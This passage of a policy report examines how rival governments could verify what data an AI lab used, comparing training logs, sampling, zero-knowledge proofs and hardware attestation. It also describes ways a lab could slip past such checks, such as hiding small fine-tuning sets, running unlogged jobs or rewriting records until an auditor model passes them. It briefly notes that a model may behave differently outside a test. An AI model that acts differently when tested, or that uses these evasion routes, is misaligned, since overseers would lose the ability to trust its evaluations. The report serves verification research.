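Undeclared data were harder to find. The memorisation test can't detect them, because the checker doesn't know which records to test. Retraining could reveal additions as small as 5% of a segment, but only if the checker picked the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that a lab could add a modest amount of data to a few segments undetected. This is a serious weakness in a check for military work, because a military fine-tuning set may be small.

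The method also offered no secrecy, because the checker had to see the data, weights and code. It didn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody knows all the training data in advance. The rule about random starting weights can't apply to fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses the fine-tuning problem by starting from a base model whose hash the checker already trusts, then checking the steps that lead to the fine-tuned model.

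*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a more detailed log. Each time training updates the weights, the software records fingerprints of the weights before and after, the state of the training program, and the data used. Each entry also includes a hash that depends on the previous one, so the lab can't change an old entry without breaking the chain. The software repeats a random sample of the updates to check that the recorded data and code produce the recorded change.

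The system was tested on language models with between 100 million and two billion weights. Training the largest took up to 19% longer. By repeating 1% of the training updates, the system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or swapped in amounts large enough to corrupt a model.

A hidden military job might involve fewer updates. If the software could catch a false update only by repeating it, repeating a 1% sample of updates would have about a 95% chance of exposing a job of 300 updates, but only about a 10% chance of exposing a job of ten.

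The log is also only as reliable as the software that signs it. That software runs on the lab's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the lab can't forge its signatures or modify its code. This assumption may be good enough for their main purpose, which is to let researchers trust one another's published results. But a state's intelligence service would have far more time and skill than a researcher to reverse-engineer the software. The checker also needs the starting weights, so checking a fine-tuned commercial model would require a copy of the lab's base model.

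### How many records to check

Suppose a lab has committed to its dataset and lets a checker open n records at random. If a fraction f of the records are misdescribed, each check has a probability of 1 − f of missing them. The chance that at least one check finds a misdescribed record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Fraction misdescribed | Records checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
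| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| One in a million | 3,000 | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the checker always recognises a misdescribed record. If 0.1% of records were misdescribed and the checker recognised only half of those it examined, 3,000 checks would have a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%.

As the last row shows, a lab could easily hide a small fine-tuning set in a large dataset. If it hid 1,000 labelled pictures of missile launchers among a billion ordinary records, the checker would need to open about three million records for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the pictures.

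Suppose instead that the rules made the lab commit to each stage of training separately, and that the same 1,000 pictures were in a fine-tuning set of 10,000. Thirty checks would then give a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Separate commitments for every stage would therefore help much more than a somewhat larger sample. They would have to cover intermediate stages, such as the one in which Park and colleagues trained their model on field manuals. A lab could still mix its military pictures into the pre-training data, though the pictures might then have less effect on the finished model.

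Neither side should choose the sample alone, because the lab would pick harmless records and the checker might pick the most commercially valuable ones. The two sides could use a coin-flip protocol, in which each commits to a secret number and then reveals it, and the two numbers together determine which records the lab must open.

Sampling can't find data that the lab left out of the commitment. If the launcher pictures aren't in any committed dataset, a checker could open every record without finding one. Repeating logged updates may expose extra data used in a declared run, but not a separate run that the lab never logged. The checker would have to find that run by accounting for the lab's computing use, and a small job could easily escape notice.

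*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record data centre traffic that might catch unlogged runs. Devices on the cables would hash everything that entered or left a data centre, and an auditor could later demand some of the original data for checks in a secure facility. This would make it hard for a lab to send out the results of an undeclared job unnoticed. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The devices would only cover data centres that inspectors knew about.

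### Zero-knowledge proofs

When a lab opens 3,000 records to a checker, the checker sees everything in them, which might include hospital X-rays or a customer's documents. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lab show that a statement about its secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. The lab expresses a computation as a large set of equations and proves that its committed data satisfy them. The checker can usually verify the proof much faster than it could repeat the computation. If the cryptography is sound, the lab has only a negligible chance of getting a false proof accepted.

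*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by what they prove:

- that a committed model produced a particular output;
- that each step of training used the committed data and weights;
- that the training or the finished model has some property, such as a claimed score on a test.

A proof of every training step would be the most useful for judging a model's purpose, because it ties the model to its training data, but it is very slow to produce. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a 2024 system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' main experiment would take more than six months.

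Fine-tuning may be more manageable because developers can keep the base model fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Each proof then has to cover far fewer weight changes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* therefore treats this kind of fine-tuning as the natural starting point. This is encouraging because fine-tuning data usually reveal more about a lab's purpose than pre-training data do.

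In Liang and colleagues' method, the lab proves how well its finished model does on a test, rather than proving the training steps. The lab commits to the model's weights before the checker chooses the test material, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The checker could verify each in under half a second. These times cover only the main operations inside the model, on short texts, so a complete proof would probably take longer.

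This method would stop a lab from secretly substituting another model during the test, but it doesn't show what data the lab trained on. A genuine score can also mislead if the model behaves differently outside the test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this with malware that stays inactive until it reaches its real target.

A system called ZkAudit comes closer to what a foreign government needs. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, the lab first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask the lab to run a computation on the hidden data or weights and prove that the result is correct. They might ask how many records a particular program classifies as military, and learn only the number.

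The survey also stresses that proving training is much harder than proving a model's outputs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), which considers agreements between rival states, proposes monitoring equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. The design combines network taps, which copy data passing along cables, with an auditing environment that produces the information disclosed to the other side. That environment might have to handle secret data, so both governments would need to be confident that only the information meant for disclosure could leave it.

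### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip provides evidence of what software it ran:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip.
2. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with the key.
3. The checker confirms the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed software.

If the agreed software also logs a hash of all the data it uses, the checker can connect those data to the training run. This could take much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip doesn't have to prove every calculation.

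However, the checker has to trust that the manufacturer didn't keep a copy of the chip's key or build in a back door, and that the owner can't extract the key. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American chip's evidence about an American lab, and American officials would be equally suspicious of a Chinese chip.

Baker and colleagues note that some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips. They think these could eventually leave smaller margins of error than external sensors or interviews. But they list unsolved problems, including how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. States might also have to replace insecure chips, which could be the largest cost. They expect that a determined state could get round these checks until research progresses.

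In a simpler version, whoever operates the computers does the signing. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits data and a model to a training service, which trains the model and signs hashes of the inputs and results. The trial version handled small tasks using tables and images. This arrangement may suit a company and its customers, but two rival governments would still have to agree on who ran the service.

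| Method | What it can prove | What it relies on | Reported cost | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcript (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data produced the model, apart from small additions | A checker who can see the data and weights | About 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining | Up to one billion weights |
| Chained log (Liu and Sharma) | Logged updates used the declared data and code | Signing software that the lab can't forge | Up to 1.19 times the training time | Two billion weights |
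| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every step used the committed data | Sound cryptography | About 15 minutes a step in one 2024 system | An image-recognition network in that system |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | A committed model achieved the score | Sound cryptography | 131 seconds for the largest model | 13 billion weights, main operations only |
| Hardware attestation | A chip ran particular software | An honest manufacturer and a chip nobody has tampered with | Possibly new chips | Some features already common, but not tested against a hostile state |

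### What the answers give away

A zero-knowledge proof hides the data behind an answer but reveals the answer. In Liang and colleagues' system, the checker can ask how well the model predicts a given text. An unusually good prediction suggests that the lab trained on that text, so a checker allowed enough questions could test for a customer's documents one at a time. Even if the answers are only yes or no, 20 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one item from about a million.

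Daley demands "filterability", which means separating compliance information from secrets. This would apply to these answers as well as to the files. Daley wants designers to specify what each check could reveal beyond the compliance claim. They would then test what a rival could learn by repeating questions or combining the answers with other information, and limit how long anyone could keep the results.

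According to Daley, recent work on minimal disclosure shows a way to measure and reduce this leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. It doesn't show that an entire monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic, arguing that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing state or company secrets. That seems plausible for narrow questions, such as whether a model's training used a particular file, but whether the lab was doing military work is a much broader question.

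### Defining "military" for a checker

A computer can prove that a run used the data a lab committed to, but someone must first decide which data or uses count as military. Baker and colleagues similarly say that, in AI agreements generally, proof that a lab followed a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose.

Negotiators could define military work in several ways, each with obvious gaps:

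- *By source.* A rule could cover all data from armed forces. It would catch weather records that a navy had published, but miss pictures of missile launchers that a lab had generated itself.
- *By content.* A rule could cover labelled images of weapons. It would catch datasets made for arms control research, but might miss a general navigation dataset meant for a missile.
- *By customer.* A rule could cover anything an army paid for. It would catch a program for processing pensions, but miss work that an army bought through a front company.
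- *By use.* A rule could cover choosing targets or controlling weapons. This is probably closest to what a foreign government worries about, but a proof about training can't show how anyone will use the model.

Even a list of banned files would miss some banned content. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that it can be unclear whether something is "in" a training set. Park and colleagues used a language model to turn defence texts into questions and answers. A checker who looked only for hashes of the original texts would find none, even though the model trained on the questions and answers had learned from the texts' contents.

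An AI model could make these judgements instead. The forum post *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes putting a trusted language model on a trusted computer, where it could read a lab's secret files and release only its conclusion. But the post acknowledges that both parties would still have to agree on what the model should do and what happens when it makes a mistake.

Such mistakes could be common. If the model wrongly flagged one civilian record in a thousand, a lab with a million civilian records would have about 1,000 false alarms. It would then have to show those records to somebody or remain under suspicion. The lab would also want to see the model's instructions in advance, to make sure they weren't written to extract trade secrets. But if it could also run the model itself, it could rewrite its military records until they passed.

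Human experts could decide the difficult cases, but their judgements are hard to turn into equations. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses known limits on how efficiently anyone can check a computation that depends on an outside source of answers. A panel of experts would be such a source, so a proof might show only that the lab had followed the panel's decisions. Both governments would still have to trust those decisions.

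A narrow definition of military inputs may be the most practical. Governments could agree on a short list of items, such as labelled images of particular weapons and scoring rules that reward successful attacks. A lab could then try to prove that its training used nothing on the list. A successful proof would rule out some of the most worrying kinds of training, though it wouldn't establish that the model was civilian.

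### Changes after the check

A proof about a model applies to one set of weights. Any further training changes the weights and their hash, so the new version needs a new proof.

Ordinary technical changes can also make a model hard to identify. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines quantized models, which are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely so they can run on cheaper computers. To trace a copy to its original reliably, a checker needs the original weights, the compression settings, any data used to adjust the compression, and details of the software. Without these, a government that found an unfamiliar model on an army's computers might be unable to tell whether it was a compressed version of an approved civilian model or one with extra military training.

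A lab could log each new version of a model as a continuation of the last, which would make declared changes easier to follow. But an army with a copy of the weights could fine-tune them elsewhere without logging the change.

The checks would also have to be quick. Daley argues that finding a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning, and recommends attestation during training. A project like Park and colleagues' took about three days, so even a weekly check could come too late. Proofs about training also wouldn't cover the documents that an army gives an approved model when it runs.
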